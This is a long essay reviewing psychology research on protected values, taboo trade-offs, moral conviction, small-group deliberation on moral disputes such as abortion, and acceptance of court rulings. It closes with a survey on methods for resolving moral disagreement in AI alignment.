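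If Paul had an absolute demand about the limit and Clare did not, he would keep it at twelve weeks however much she offered. Baron and Leshner point out that a single person could dominate a decision this way. Negotiators therefore have a reason to claim absolute values they don't hold, and a mediator who believes every such claim will reward bluffing.

The successful bargain between Clare and Paul requires opponents to protect different things, and there is some evidence that political opponents do. *Omission and Compromise* (Di Battista, Pivetti and colleagues, 2020) asked 224 Italians how willing they would be to neglect moral norms in exchange for money. People on the left and in the centre were more reluctant to give up norms of care and fairness than norms of loyalty, authority and purity. People on the left were also more willing than the other participants to compromise on loyalty,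 authority and purity. This was a convenience sample with an average age of 28, and the money was imaginary. The pattern also may not hold on abortion, where one side may see the whole dispute as a matter of care for the fetus and the other as a matter of care for the woman.

### The administrator who thought too long

People may object to others even considering a trade. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, argue that some comparisons damage the thing compared. A man who works out how much money he would take to end a friendship has shown that he is a poor friend, even if he refuses it. They predicted that observers would be morally outraged by a person who considers a taboo trade-off, and that people would afterwards want to reaffirm the value, a response they call *moral cleansing*.

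In their first experiment, between 1991 and 1994, they recruited 127 students from campus political groups ranging from libertarians to Marxists. The students judged ordinary purchases, such as food or a lawyer's services, and purchases that American law forbids or restricts, such as votes, human organs, and the right to adopt an orphan. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 2.68 for ordinary purchases and 4.48 for taboo ones. Libertarians were hardly annoyed by either, while socialists objected more than the others even to ordinary purchases. These comparisons are rough because only 12 students were classified as libertarians and 14 as socialists, but they indicate that a trade is taboo only within a particular moral community.

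In the second experiment, 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital administrator. In the taboo version, Robert could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on other hospital needs. In the tragic version, he had one liver and could save either Johnny or an equally sick six-year-old boy. Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, while others read that he found it very difficult and decided only after much thought. Tetlock and colleagues also varied whether he saved Johnny.

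| Robert's choice | Outrage after a quick, easy decision | Outrage after a long, difficult decision |
|---|---|---|
| A child's life against $1 million | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| One child's life against another's | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Long thought made Robert look worse when he weighed a life against money, but better when he weighed one life against another. In the choice involving money, it counted against him even when he did what most participants wanted and chose Johnny. Outrage averaged 1.51, the lowest figure in the experiment, when he chose Johnny quickly, and 3.43 when he did so after long thought. The second figure is still below the midpoint of the scale, so participants thought less of him for hesitating but did not condemn him outright. Outrage was highest, at 5.71, when he thought for a long time and kept the money for the hospital.

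Whenever Robert took a long time to decide in the story, he also found the choice hard, so participants may have objected to the time or to the difficulty. The distinction matters for deliberation because a citizens' panel can spend a whole weekend examining a question without any member being tempted by the money. But people outside the panel may not see the distinction. A politician who agrees to "look at all the options" on a sacred matter risks being blamed for looking, and an opponent can exploit that.

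To measure moral cleansing, Tetlock and colleagues asked participants, who had only read about Robert's decision, whether they would volunteer for a campaign to increase organ donation. Willingness averaged 4.88 out of 7 after the taboo version and 4.06 after the tragic one. It averaged 5.33 when Robert had found the taboo decision difficult, and it stayed near this level even when he ended up saving Johnny.

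In the first experiment, mainstream liberals and conservatives were also more willing to campaign against a proposed market in adoption rights if they had just considered a list of taboo trades. Their average willingness was about 5.6, compared with about 4.4 for those asked before they considered the list.

These results have two possible explanations, and Tetlock and colleagues accept that both may be true. Thinking about the trade may leave people feeling dirty, so they try to feel clean again. Or they may learn of a practical problem from the story, such as a shortage of donated livers, and want to help solve it. The experiments measured only stated intentions, and the proposed market in adoption rights was fictitious.

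In a later experiment in the same article, Tetlock and colleagues presented Christians with hypothetical claims about the Bible, for example that Jesus would have developed a different personality if Joseph had left Mary. Fundamentalists were the most likely to reject such claims, and merely considering them prompted moral cleansing. If a facilitator opens a discussion between believers and non-believers with "suppose, for the sake of argument", some of the believers may experience it as an attack, even though the facilitator may consider it neutral. They may then leave more attached to their position.

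### Moral conviction and political compromise

Moral convictions appear to have an effect in ordinary politics similar to that of sacred values in the hospital story. Decety and colleagues list an unwillingness to compromise among the harmful consequences of moral conviction. In *No Compromise*, the political scientist Timothy Ryan (2017) found that people whose attitudes on an issue were more moralized were more opposed to compromise on it, readier to punish politicians who compromised, and more willing to forgo material gains. This held for economic issues as well as social ones. In *Moral Obstinacy in Political Negotiations*, Delton, DeScioli and Ryan (2020) found similar stubbornness.

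Ryan measured moral conviction but did not manipulate it, so something else about these people might explain their refusals. Still, refusing a gain is stronger evidence than calling one's position non-negotiable, because the person gives something up.

Newer studies have found protected values in other settings. In *Do I care for you or for me?*, participants decided whether to help another person, then said whether they would change their decision for any amount of money. When the decision involved a protected value, they were less willing to change it and more confident that it was right. The difference in willingness was smaller among people who scored high on the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. *Big Data in Insurance*, a Swiss survey, found that people with protected values objected more strongly to insurers using data about their creditworthiness or social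 media activity.

### How firm the refusals are

Baron and Leshner suspected that many people declare a value absolute without having thought about exceptions. For example, someone may agree that no benefit could justify cutting down a rainforest because they did not think of a cure for malaria. In seven small experiments, each with 46 to 63 participants, Baron and Leshner tried to talk people out of their protected values, or at least to find out when people would make exceptions.

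The simplest method was to ask for counterexamples. In the clearest test, 63 people said whether each of eight harms, such as causing the extinction of fish species, could ever be acceptable. Some of them then had to think of a benefit that would justify each harm, for some or all of the harms, and everybody answered the original questions again. Among those challenged on half of the harms, the proportion of protected values (harms judged never acceptable) fell from 48% to 34% for the challenged harms and stayed about the same for the others (46% before, 47% after). In an earlier experiment with 15 situations, the overall proportion did not change significantly (57% before, 54% after).

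So counterexamples do work on some people, but even the more successful challenge left about 70% as many values protected as before. Participants with protected values came up with 33 counterexamples, and 20 of these traded like for like, such as some lives to save more lives or some species to save more species. Only nine named a different kind of benefit, which could be as weighty as human life. Someone who would sacrifice two species to save twenty has admitted an exception without naming a price in money.

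Making the harm unlikely had a larger effect. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people whether they would approve a genetically engineered wheat that might cause harms such as deaths from allergy or the extinction of a wild plant. People with a protected value said that the wheat would be acceptable only if it caused no harm, or not even then. They still approved it in 43% of cases when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million. When the chance was 1 in 10, their approval fell to 7.5%. People without a protected value approved it in 85.5% and 33.7% of cases, respectively.

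A person with strictly lexical preferences could not answer like this. Someone who thinks no benefit makes up for losing a species must also reject any risk of losing one, because a government that repeatedly accepts a small risk will eventually lose a species. But people may treat 1 in 10 million as zero, so Baron and Leshner ran another experiment in which they also varied the number of violations, from one to 125. Approval fell as the number rose, by about as much for protected values as for unprotected ones. They conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held".

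This is the most serious objection to treating sacred values as a fixed limit on agreement, and it should make mediators slower to give up when someone says "never". The evidence for it is strongest for values that people rarely have to defend, since the items included dolphins, old paintings, and the recording of Native American languages. Most participants were students who earned a few dollars for a questionnaire, and no congregation or party was watching whether they held firm. Later researchers presented offers of money and apology to people living through an armed conflict, which is a much harder test.

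The results on risk are also of little use in a dispute about abortion, because opponents think that each abortion ends a life, not that it carries a small chance of harm. Small risks are more relevant to war, where a government might ask whether people would accept a slight chance of civilian deaths from an air strike. Even there, someone who accepts the risk once may object when the strikes become routine.

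Baron and Leshner also noticed that the order of questions mattered. In the experiment on numbers of violations, people with protected values accepted 36% of the actions when they judged them before stating their values, and 18% when they stated their values first. They found this difficult to interpret, but suggest that people who have just declared a principle try to stay consistent with it. If so, a facilitator who starts by asking everyone to state their core values may make later compromise harder. Discussing particular cases first might work better, but the experiment did not involve discussion.

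### Turning a taboo trade-off into a tragic one

The alternative to Johnny's transplant was better equipment and salaries high enough to attract talented doctors. Good equipment and good doctors also save lives. If Robert had told the hospital's board that the same $1 million would pay for intensive care beds that would save three other children, the board would have been comparing one child with three, and Robert would probably have got credit for agonising over the choice.

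The lexical model explains why this works. In the original description, one option saves a life and the other saves none, so a person who puts lives first chooses the transplant without considering the money. In the new description, the transplant saves one life and spending the money on beds saves three, so the same principle allows that person to choose the beds without putting a price on Johnny.

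People do seem to find such choices acceptable. In the tragic version of Tetlock's story, outrage was about the same whether Robert saved Johnny (3.72) or the other boy (3.81). In another of Baron and Leshner's experiments, 52 people imagined being the American president and having to cut one of two government programmes. When both programmes served values that a participant protected, participants nonetheless said in 66% of cases that cutting either would not be immoral. (They were weighing their own values against each other, which is easier than weighing one's own against an opponent's.)

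*Tetlock and Taboo*, a summary of Tetlock's research, reports that about 90% of people surveyed opposed markets in organs and adoption. Di Battista and colleagues cite research in which seemingly absolute opposition to organ sales fell substantially when researchers emphasised that the sales would save many lives.

A new description can also make an acceptable choice taboo. Tetlock and colleagues asked participants to act as insurance agents and price fire cover in a high-risk neighbourhood. Some then learned that most residents were Black. Although the fire risk had not changed, 27 of 52 racial liberals lowered their price, compared with 9 of 40 moderates and 2 of 48 conservatives. Activists do something similar when they point out who will bear the cost of a policy that officials have presented as routine budgeting.

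Whether recasting a choice is honest depends on the facts. If the hospital has a fixed budget and the board would buy the beds, the original description left out three children who would die, and Robert has corrected it. If the money would go to new offices, he is using the children's deaths to win an argument. Almost any sum of money could save a life somewhere, so officials can defend almost any cut this way. A deliberating group can protect itself by asking what the money would buy, how reliable the estimate of lives saved is, and who will make sure the money is spent as promised.

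Describing a trade in new terms, even honest ones, does not sway everyone. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, gave people environmental dilemmas and described the outcomes either positively or negatively. The wording had a robust effect on participants with few protected values and none on those with strong ones. The study did not test recasting a taboo trade-off as a tragic one, which adds information as well as changing the wording. But its result suggests that rewording alone is least likely to move the people a mediator most needs to reach.

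For a pro-life legislator, the recast offer might be a law that raises the limit on abortion but also pays for contraception and support for mothers, with good evidence that it would reduce the total number of abortions. If she wants as few abortions as possible, she has a strong reason to vote for it. But if her rule is about what she herself may permit, and she considers one abortion as bad as 100, the lower total will not persuade her, because she would still be voting to allow something she believes nobody may allow.

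## Small groups asked to agree on moral disputes

Experiments in which opponents talk to each other have produced results that seem to conflict. In one, students who disagreed about an issue of moral conviction struggled to agree even on how to decide it. In another, more than 3,000 people at an event in Buenos Aires discussed moral cases in groups of three, and most discussions ended in agreement within two minutes.

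### Agreeing on a procedure

In an experiment reported in *Moral Conviction*, Skitka, Bauman and Sargis (2005) put college students into small groups, some like-minded and some divided, and asked each group to agree on a fair procedure for deciding an issue. Nobody had to give up their position on the issue itself. The researchers compared issues the students saw in terms of moral conviction with issues on which they had strong but non-moral attitudes.

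According to the experiment's research grant summary on Grantome, a database of funded projects, moral values form the core of a person's identity, so people experience a threat to a moral position as a threat to themselves and defend it more vigorously than other strong attitudes. The researchers therefore expected people to find it much harder to negotiate a procedure when the issue was moral.

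As predicted, stronger moral conviction in divided groups went with less goodwill, less cooperation, and more difficulty coming up with a procedure. Skitka, Bauman and Sargis controlled for other measures of attitude strength, so these problems did not come simply from students caring a lot about the issue. However, they could not assign convictions at random, so students with moral convictions may have differed from the others in unmeasured ways.

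One likely reason is that a procedure for settling a live dispute usually favours one side. If students have to choose between a referendum on abortion and a ruling by judges, each can guess which would produce the answer they want, so their disagreement about abortion carries over to the choice of procedure.

### Two minutes to agree on a number

Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) ran the experiments in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* on live audiences at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires and the 2017 TED conference in Vancouver. They analysed data from 3,288 people in 1,096 complete groups in Buenos Aires and 582 people in 194 groups in Vancouver.

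The speakers on stage read out short stories in which someone does something controversial. Each person privately rated the action from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable), and their confidence in that rating, also from 0 to 10. They then formed groups of three with people sitting near them in other rows and discussed each story for up to two minutes. Each group wrote down a rating if they could agree on one, and an X if they could not. The speakers told them there was no advantage or disadvantage in agreeing. In Buenos Aires, people gave private ratings again after the discussions.

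The stories divided the audience. Depending on the story, between 34% and 56% of people chose 0 or 10. Even so, about 73% of the discussions in Buenos Aires ended with an agreed number. (This figure follows from the sample sizes in one of the statistical tests, which compares 9,498 ratings from groups that agreed with 3,549 from groups that did not.)

Groups agreed less often when their members' ratings were further apart. Navajas and colleagues compared two explanations for how widely divided groups could still agree. Under majority rule, two people with similar views pull the third towards them, so a group that starts at 0, 9 and 10 should agree fairly easily. Under mediation, someone in the middle brings the two extremes together, so a group that starts at 0, 5 and 10 should agree more easily than one that starts at 0, 9 and 10.

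To tell the two apart, they measured how lopsided each group was:

lopsidedness = |mean rating − middle rating| / standard deviation

For ratings of 0, 5 and 10, the mean and the middle rating are both 5, so lopsidedness is zero. For 0, 9 and 10, the mean is 6.3 and the middle rating is 9, which gives a lopsidedness of 0.48, the highest in the data. Among groups with the same range of ratings, the more balanced ones agreed more often, as mediation predicts. Part of this effect may be statistical. When 98 students rated the stories twice without talking to anyone, and the researchers sorted them into imaginary groups of three, ratings in the balanced groups also converged slightly more than those in the lopsided groups.

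Confidence provides better evidence for mediation. People with middling ratings were usually less confident than people at the extremes, but 29.4% of those who chose 5 rated their confidence 8 or higher. Groups agreed more often when the middle member was confident and when the member who found the action least acceptable was not. The middle member's rating also influenced the group's number more than either of the other ratings did, especially if that member was confident. Navajas and colleagues call such members "confident grays". In the imaginary groups, a confident middle member made no detectable difference, so the effect seems to depend on conversation.

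However, the researchers did not randomly assign confident moderates to groups or record what anyone said. Someone who confidently answered 5 might have been a skilled mediator, or might have thought the case through and found good arguments on both sides. An organiser who wanted to use the finding would need to know which explanation was right.

### Agreed ratings and private ratings

The private ratings from Buenos Aires are less encouraging than the agreed ones. The table shows the standard deviation of the ratings for each story, which measures how spread out they are.

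| Story | Private ratings before | Agreed group ratings | Private ratings after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two siblings have sex once, using contraception | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Parents smother their crying baby so that soldiers will not find and kill the family | 3.7 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| A couple ends a pregnancy in the 20th week, in a country where this is legal | 3.9 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Researchers delete an AI program that has asked them not to | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.7 |

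After discussion, the audience's private opinions were slightly further apart than before on three of the four stories, including abortion. The agreed ratings were closer together on all four, but they leave out every group that wrote an X instead of a rating, and combining three people's views into one number tends to remove extremes.

The groups that reached a consensus about abortion also disagreed with one another. A quarter of them settled on a rating of 1 or less and a quarter on 8 or more. One group could agree that the couple had acted terribly while another, a few rows away, agreed that they had done little or nothing wrong.

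Some people moved towards their opponents. In groups that reached agreement, the first rating of the person at one extreme helped predict the later private rating of the person at the other. This did not happen in groups that failed to agree. Of the participants with extreme views, 45.5% changed their private rating after discussion, compared with 12.8% of those who rated the stories twice without talking. But people can move within their groups of three while ratings across the whole room spread further apart, because different groups move in different directions. The average rating became more extreme in 41.1% of discussions and less extreme in 42.5%. Shifts towards the middle were larger, averaging 1.49 points, compared with 1.11 for shifts towards the extremes.

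### Why one experiment looks hopeful and the other does not

A rating scale makes agreement easy. Three people who start at 0, 5 and 10 can settle on 5 without deciding whether the couple did anything wrong, and each can interpret the 5 differently. The students in the 2005 experiment could not compromise this way, because there is no obvious halfway point between a referendum and a panel of judges. Legislators who must either permit or forbid an abortion at 20 weeks face the same problem.

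The two experiments also differ in that Skitka, Bauman and Sargis measured moral conviction, whereas Navajas and colleagues asked only about acceptability and confidence. Presumably few people in the audience had a settled conviction about deleting an AI program. Most of those with strong convictions may have been in the groups that failed to agree, which would make the two sets of results consistent. A confident opponent of the action made agreement less likely, which fits this explanation, although confidence is at best a rough substitute for conviction.

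The effect of the stories' abstractness is harder to judge. Abortion was a current political issue in Buenos Aires, since Argentina did not legalise abortion on request until the end of 2020. However, the story concerned one couple's conduct in a country where abortion was already legal. Two people could disagree about Argentine law and still partly agree on whether this couple should have acted sooner. The 73% figure also combines all four stories, so the agreement rate for abortion may have been lower.

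The people in Buenos Aires were mostly strangers, which probably explains less than it might seem to. The students of 2005 were not delegates of rival movements either, and neither experiment held anyone accountable to a party or a congregation for what they agreed to. Real opponents usually are accountable to someone, which suggests that both experiments make agreement look easier than it would be between activists.

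The groups in Buenos Aires most likely agreed because the task allowed people to compromise and many of them had no strong conviction to give up. Researchers could test this by measuring moral conviction before the discussion, then asking half of the groups for a rating and the other half for a yes or no. If groups with strong convictions agreed on ratings but not on yes-or-no answers, the rating scale would be the main reason for the agreement.

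### What people accept together and believe alone

A group may also reach a verdict that its members do not hold in private. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami found evidence of this in experiments on moral dilemmas (*Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, 2022). In the title, "utilitarian" means approving of whatever produces the most good overall, even if it breaks a moral rule.

In one scenario, a journalist discovers that a foreign government ordered a murder in Germany. Publishing the evidence would wreck a trade agreement that will create 10,000 jobs, so the journalist keeps quiet. Participants rated how morally acceptable this was on a scale from 1 to 7. In every scenario the character broke a norm to benefit many people, so a higher rating meant a more utilitarian judgment.

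*Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (Keshmirian, 2021) describes an earlier version of the study in detail. In the first experiment, 73 people in 16 groups met face to face. They judged 16 scenarios alone, discussed eight of them for up to three minutes each to reach a joint rating, and then judged all 16 alone again. The joint ratings were more utilitarian than the private ratings made either before or after the discussions. The average private rating hardly changed, whether or not the group had discussed the scenario, so people had agreed to joint ratings that they did not adopt as their own.

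The second experiment, with 70 people in 15 groups on Zoom, is less clear. Private ratings averaged 3.87 before the discussion, joint ratings averaged 4.11, and private ratings afterwards averaged 4.01. The final private ratings did not differ significantly from the initial ones or from the joint ratings. The averages suggest that more than half of the shift lasted in private, but the experiment was too small to show whether it did. Only the face-to-face experiment provides good evidence that the shift disappears.

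These averages cannot show whether the members of a group moved closer together. If one person moves from 2 to 4 and another from 6 to 4, the average stays at 4 even though the two now agree. The experiments show that groups did not shift their members' private judgments in one direction, but members may still have converged within their groups.

Keshmirian and her co-authors suggest that groups become more utilitarian because being in a group makes it less stressful to approve of breaking a rule. In the second experiment, people reported less stress after the joint stage than before it, but their stress was lower still after the final private stage. If stress alone explained the shift, their judgments should have been most utilitarian at that final stage. A later study, *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, used a statistical model to separate concern for consequences from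 concern for moral norms. Groups gave more weight to consequences than individuals did and about the same weight to norms, which counts against the idea that people in groups just care less about breaking rules.

Whatever its cause, a group's shift towards judging by consequences matters in a dispute such as abortion, where one side often argues from consequences for women and the other from a rule against killing. A panel's joint statement could favour the first side even if its members are evenly divided in private. Organisers can detect this by polling members privately after the group has endorsed its text.

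Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, found a similar shift when language models discussed dilemmas in groups. If AI representatives deliberate for the public, the discussion itself could move the outcome away from the views people gave them.

### Discussions about abortion itself

Ahn and Min (2021), in *Making Cross-Cutting Exposure More Deliberative*, held discussions about South Korea's ban on abortion, which the Constitutional Court eased in 2019. They recruited 48 people, mostly students at universities in Seoul. Few students strongly supported the ban, so Ahn and Min recruited some of its supporters at rallies about abortion. They left out anyone whose answers put them exactly in the middle, which removed the kind of moderates who seem to have helped groups agree in Buenos Aires.

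The participants received a ten-page briefing on the arguments, then chatted by text for 30 minutes under pseudonyms, in groups of eight with a facilitator. Two groups were evenly split, and in the other four, one side outnumbered the other six to two. In half the groups, the facilitator called on everyone in turn at the beginning, in the middle and at the end.

Taking turns increased the number of reasons people gave, especially among those who were outnumbered. Facing more opponents did not by itself lead people to give more reasons or speak more civilly. Both outnumbered people and those in the majority became more willing to take part in political activity on gender issues when they had guaranteed turns.

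Neither effect is a sign of agreement, though an organiser might welcome both. Someone who has spent half an hour giving reasons for a position, and then feels like campaigning for it, may be more committed to it than before. Ahn and Min also found that people in the minority expressed less empathy for the other side than people in the majority did, and that turn-taking did not change this. Ahn and Min did not report whether anyone changed their mind about the ban.

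Only eight people in the experiment were outnumbered, four with guaranteed turns and four without. Members of the same chat also influence one another, so one friendly or hostile group could have produced much of the difference. The study tentatively supports giving minorities guaranteed turns to speak, but it doesn't support the idea that hearing from more opponents makes people more sympathetic to them.

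Two larger experiments in the United States took moral conviction into account. After the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in June 2022, ending the constitutional right to abortion, undergraduates at a Midwestern university imagined discussing abortion with someone on the other side. Some read that the experimenter would enforce rules, such as equal speaking time and a ban on incivility, while others read about a discussion without rules. The opponent made either an ordinary pro-life or pro-choice argument, or a version of it with hostile phrases added.

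In the first experiment, with 481 students, rules made participants see the process as fairer, feel less anger and anxiety, and become more willing to deliberate, whether their moral convictions were weak or strong. The rules also reduced the effects of a hostile argument. In the second experiment, 505 students read the opponent's argument before they learned about the rules. The benefits mostly remained for students with strong convictions, but the results were mixed for those with weak convictions, some of whom saw the process as less fair when it had rules.

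People with strong moral convictions do pay attention to how a discussion is run. They seem to value protection from an abusive opponent, perhaps because they expect to meet one. This qualifies the 2005 result, in which divided groups with strong convictions had trouble cooperating without anyone to enforce such rules. However, enforced civility is much easier to accept than a procedure that might let the other side win. The American students also only read about a discussion. They did not have to take part in one or live with a decision they thought wrong, as people do after an unwelcome court ruling.

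### Whether conviction can rise or fall

Strong convictions are fairly durable, so discussion may not easily weaken them where they make agreement harder. Luttrell and Togans (2020) followed people's attitudes over time and found that the more moralized ones tended to be more stable, although the size of the effect varied by topic.

People can easily come to see an opinion as moral. The Jury Expert, a magazine for trial consultants, describes experiments in which Luttrell, Petty and colleagues led some participants to believe that one of their existing opinions had a moral basis. Although these participants had received no new argument for the opinion, a persuasive message then changed it less than it changed the same opinion in people who thought theirs had a non-moral basis. A facilitator who introduces a topic as "one of the great moral questions of our time" could unintentionally have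 a similar effect.

Psychologists disagree about how moralization usually happens. Some theories trace it to gut feelings or to the belief that an action harms someone. Skitka, Wisneski and Brandt (2018) conclude in *Attitude moralization* that the evidence challenges both ideas.

The kind of argument people hear seems to affect how willing they are to compromise. In *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes*, Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) gave Americans moral or practical arguments against two uses of big data, crime surveillance and hiring algorithms. Across three experiments with 4,756 people in total, both kinds of argument persuaded people to oppose the technologies. But the moral arguments strengthened moral conviction and made people less willing to compromise, while the practical arguments weakened moral conviction. Exploratory analyses suggested that anger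 and disgust may have caused the increase in conviction, and that thoughts about financial cost may have caused the decrease.

A discussion in which everyone explains their deepest moral reasons may improve understanding but make people less willing to compromise. A human or AI mediator could instead steer the group towards practical questions, such as how a law would work and what it would cost. This may well help with surveillance or hiring, since most people have not held a view on either for long.

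Practical arguments are riskier in a dispute over abortion. Someone who believes that abortion kills a child may hear an argument about the cost to the health service as an offer to trade a life for money, and react as people did to the hospital administrator who hesitated over Johnny's transplant. Practical arguments about lives, such as evidence on deaths from unsafe abortions, would not suggest that trade, but the experiments on big data do not show whether they would weaken anyone's conviction about abortion.

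## Accepting a verdict one believes to be wrong

Unlike the students who struggled to agree on a procedure, most people who lose a moral dispute never get to choose how it is settled. A court, a parliament or a referendum decides for them. The evidence is mixed on how readily the losers would accept the verdict. Studies of real court rulings suggest that people with strong moral convictions judge the court by whether they agree with its verdict. In a survey about ideal ways of making policy, people mostly still supported the method even when they imagined it producing a decision they opposed on abortion.

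### The ruling on assisted suicide

Oregon's Death with Dignity Act allows doctors to prescribe lethal drugs to terminally ill patients who request them. In 2001, the US Attorney General declared that doctors who did this were violating federal drug law. The Supreme Court rejected that position in *Gonzales v. Oregon* in January 2006, and the Oregon law stayed in force.

Skitka, Bauman and Lytle surveyed a national sample of Americans before and after the ruling. The first survey covered people's views on assisted suicide, how much moral conviction they attached to those views, and how fair and legitimate they thought the Court was. In the second, respondents said whether the decision was fair and whether they accepted it. People gave their opinion of the Court before they knew the result, so disappointment with the ruling could not have influenced that opinion.

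Skitka and colleagues recount in their review that moral conviction predicted acceptance of the Court's ruling on assisted suicide better than prior views of the Court did. Opponents with strong convictions considered the ruling unfair and not binding, while supporters with strong convictions considered it fair and binding, regardless of how legitimate they had thought the Court before. If trust in a court leads people to accept its rulings, people who trusted the Court beforehand should have been readier to accept this one, even if they opposed assisted suicide.

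*Moral and religious convictions* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2018) reports that, among people with strong moral convictions, supporters saw the Court as more legitimate after the ruling and opponents saw it as less legitimate. Both groups were judging the Court by its answer, so the supporters' new confidence may not survive the next ruling they dislike.

The justices decided that the Attorney General lacked the power to stop doctors from following Oregon's law, not whether assisted suicide is right. Someone could consistently oppose assisted suicide and believe each state should decide for itself. Most opponents with strong convictions don't seem to have drawn this distinction, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that people who cannot agree on what to do can agree on who decides.

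Religious conviction worked differently from moral conviction about assisted suicide, and the two correlated only weakly (0.32, or about 10% shared variation). People with stronger religious convictions opposed the decision, but their view of the Court's legitimacy did not change. Skitka and colleagues suggest that religious beliefs depend more on authority than moral beliefs do. If so, a court may more easily settle a dispute between people who follow their churches than one between people who have each concluded that the other side is doing wrong. In the abortion dispute, however, many believers on both sides do both.

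People with strong convictions may also distrust a court before it rules. *Trust Your Gut?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a survey in which Wisneski, Lytle and Skitka asked a representative sample of 727 American adults about the Supreme Court and assisted suicide. People with stronger moral convictions trusted the Court less to make the right decision, and more religious people trusted it more. Both effects were small. An increase of one standard deviation in moral conviction went with a decrease of about a tenth of a standard deviation in trust.

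Brittany Hanson, a co-author of Skitka's, and her collaborators later found the same pattern of reactions to the Supreme Court ruling that struck down state bans on same-sex marriage as in the Oregon case. Still, neither ruling required most opponents to do anything. They could tell a researcher that a decision was not binding without giving anything up, and an opponent of assisted suicide in Ohio had no obvious way to defy a ruling about doctors in Oregon.

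### Why a fair procedure may not be enough

Research on procedural justice has found that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily if the authority listened to them, applied its rules evenly and treated them with respect. One explanation is that people often cannot tell whether a decision is right, so they use the fairness of the procedure as evidence. But someone with a strong moral conviction already finds the right answer obvious, and concludes from a contrary ruling that something must be wrong with the court.

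In an experiment by Skitka and Houston, participants read about a criminal defendant who was either executed after a fair trial or killed by a vigilante before the trial began. Some participants believed he was guilty, some believed he was innocent, and for the rest it was unclear. Those who believed he was guilty considered his death about equally fair either way, and those who believed he was innocent considered it about equally unfair. The procedure affected participants' judgment of the outcome only when his guilt was unclear.

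Bauman and Skitka tested the idea on abortion. They told participants that a group was dividing a donation to a charity that either shared or opposed their position, and they gave only some participants a say in the decision. Participants thought it fairer to have a say than not to have one, but having a say did not make the choice of charity seem any fairer. Among people with strong convictions, only the charity's position on abortion affected how fair they thought the choice was.

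Mullen and Nadler measured behaviour by showing people a legal decision that supported, opposed or was unrelated to their moral convictions, then handing out a questionnaire with a pen and asking for both back. People were more likely to steal the pen after reading a decision that opposed their convictions than after reading one that supported them. Stealing a pen is far less serious than civil disobedience, but the result suggests that a verdict can weaken respect for rules unrelated to the dispute. *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* similarly reports that people become less willing to obey the law when they morally agree with an act that an authority punishes.

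Skitka (2002) found that having a strong moral position on abortion, civil rights or immigration was unrelated to how fair people considered political institutions, as long as those institutions did not threaten that position. People may therefore readily endorse a procedure while no decision is pending, but their endorsement is a poor guide to what they will do once the procedure produces a result they consider immoral.

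### Does procedural fairness still matter?

Jaime Napier and Tom Tyler disputed this account in 2008. Tyler is known for research on why people obey the law, much of which emphasises fair treatment. Napier and Tyler reanalysed data from earlier studies and argued that procedural fairness still matters to people with strong moral convictions, both when judging whether an outcome is fair and when deciding whether to accept it.

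In *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns About Procedural Fairness*, Skitka and Mullen (2008) replied that how people viewed the procedure *before* the decision had little or no effect on either judgment when their moral convictions were strong. They also defended their data analysis.

The timing matters because people can revise their opinion of a procedure once they know the result. Suppose that Ruth and Helen both oppose assisted suicide and both rate a court's fairness at 6 out of 7 before it rules. The court then upholds assisted suicide. Ruth is furious, rejects the ruling and lowers her rating to 2. Helen is disappointed but accepts the ruling and lowers her rating only to 5. A researcher who asked only afterwards would find that the woman who rated the court higher accepted its ruling, and might conclude that she did so because she thought the procedure was fair. But both women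 gave the court the same rating before the ruling, so those earlier ratings cannot explain why only Helen accepted it.

Later ratings are still informative. If Helen read the judgment and was impressed by how carefully the judges dealt with her side's arguments, the procedure did help, and a rating given before the hearing could not capture that. But a correlation between later ratings and acceptance cannot show whether Helen accepted the ruling because it seemed fair or called it fair because she could accept it.

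Skitka and Mullen also concede that people's views of the procedure before the decision sometimes predicted their views of it afterwards, even among those with a moral stake in the outcome. Someone may therefore refuse to accept a court's ruling and still think that the court hears cases fairly. That belief is not enough to settle the dispute, but it may matter in the next one.

Skitka and Mullen have the stronger case on whether people accept a particular decision, because ratings from before a decision are much better evidence of what the procedure contributed. The word "often" in their title is appropriate, since the data do not show that procedures stop mattering whenever morality is involved. Many people on the losing side of a moral dispute have only moderately strong convictions about it.

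Fair procedures may also matter more when both sides can still walk away. *Recent Publications on Procedural Fairness* (2016) summarises a comparison of American mediation in Northern Ireland, which led to the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, with the failed talks at Camp David in 2000. The comparison supports the hypothesis that even a mediator biased towards one side is more likely to secure an agreement if they run the process fairly. The two negotiations differ in too many ways for the comparison to establish this, but it is plausible because fair treatment in a negotiation can change what the parties agree to, whereas in court it has to reconcile the loser to someone else's decision.

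### Seven ways to make good policy

In 2022, researchers interested in AI alignment surveyed about 1,000 online workers in the United States to find out whether people who disagree about moral questions might agree on how to resolve them. If so, developers could align an AI system with the results of a method both sides endorse, instead of choosing between the two sides' current beliefs. The researchers called such methods *reflection mechanisms*.

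Respondents said how far they agreed with seven statements about where good social policy comes from or what makes it good. According to these statements, a good policy:

- comes from a representative body, such as an elected government
- comes from a team of world-class experts
- maximises happiness
- is one that most people consent to
- is one that the respondent's friends and family agree with
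- comes from thinking about the issue for a very long time
- results from a debate between well-intentioned experts who disagree

They rated all seven in four scenarios. The first specified no setting. The second was a "good future" in which everyone is much smarter than the smartest people today, is better educated than today's professors, has all their physical needs met, considers every perspective and wants the best solution. The third was set in the same future, but the mechanism reached the opposite of the respondent's moral view. The fourth was the same as the third, except that the disagreement was about abortion.

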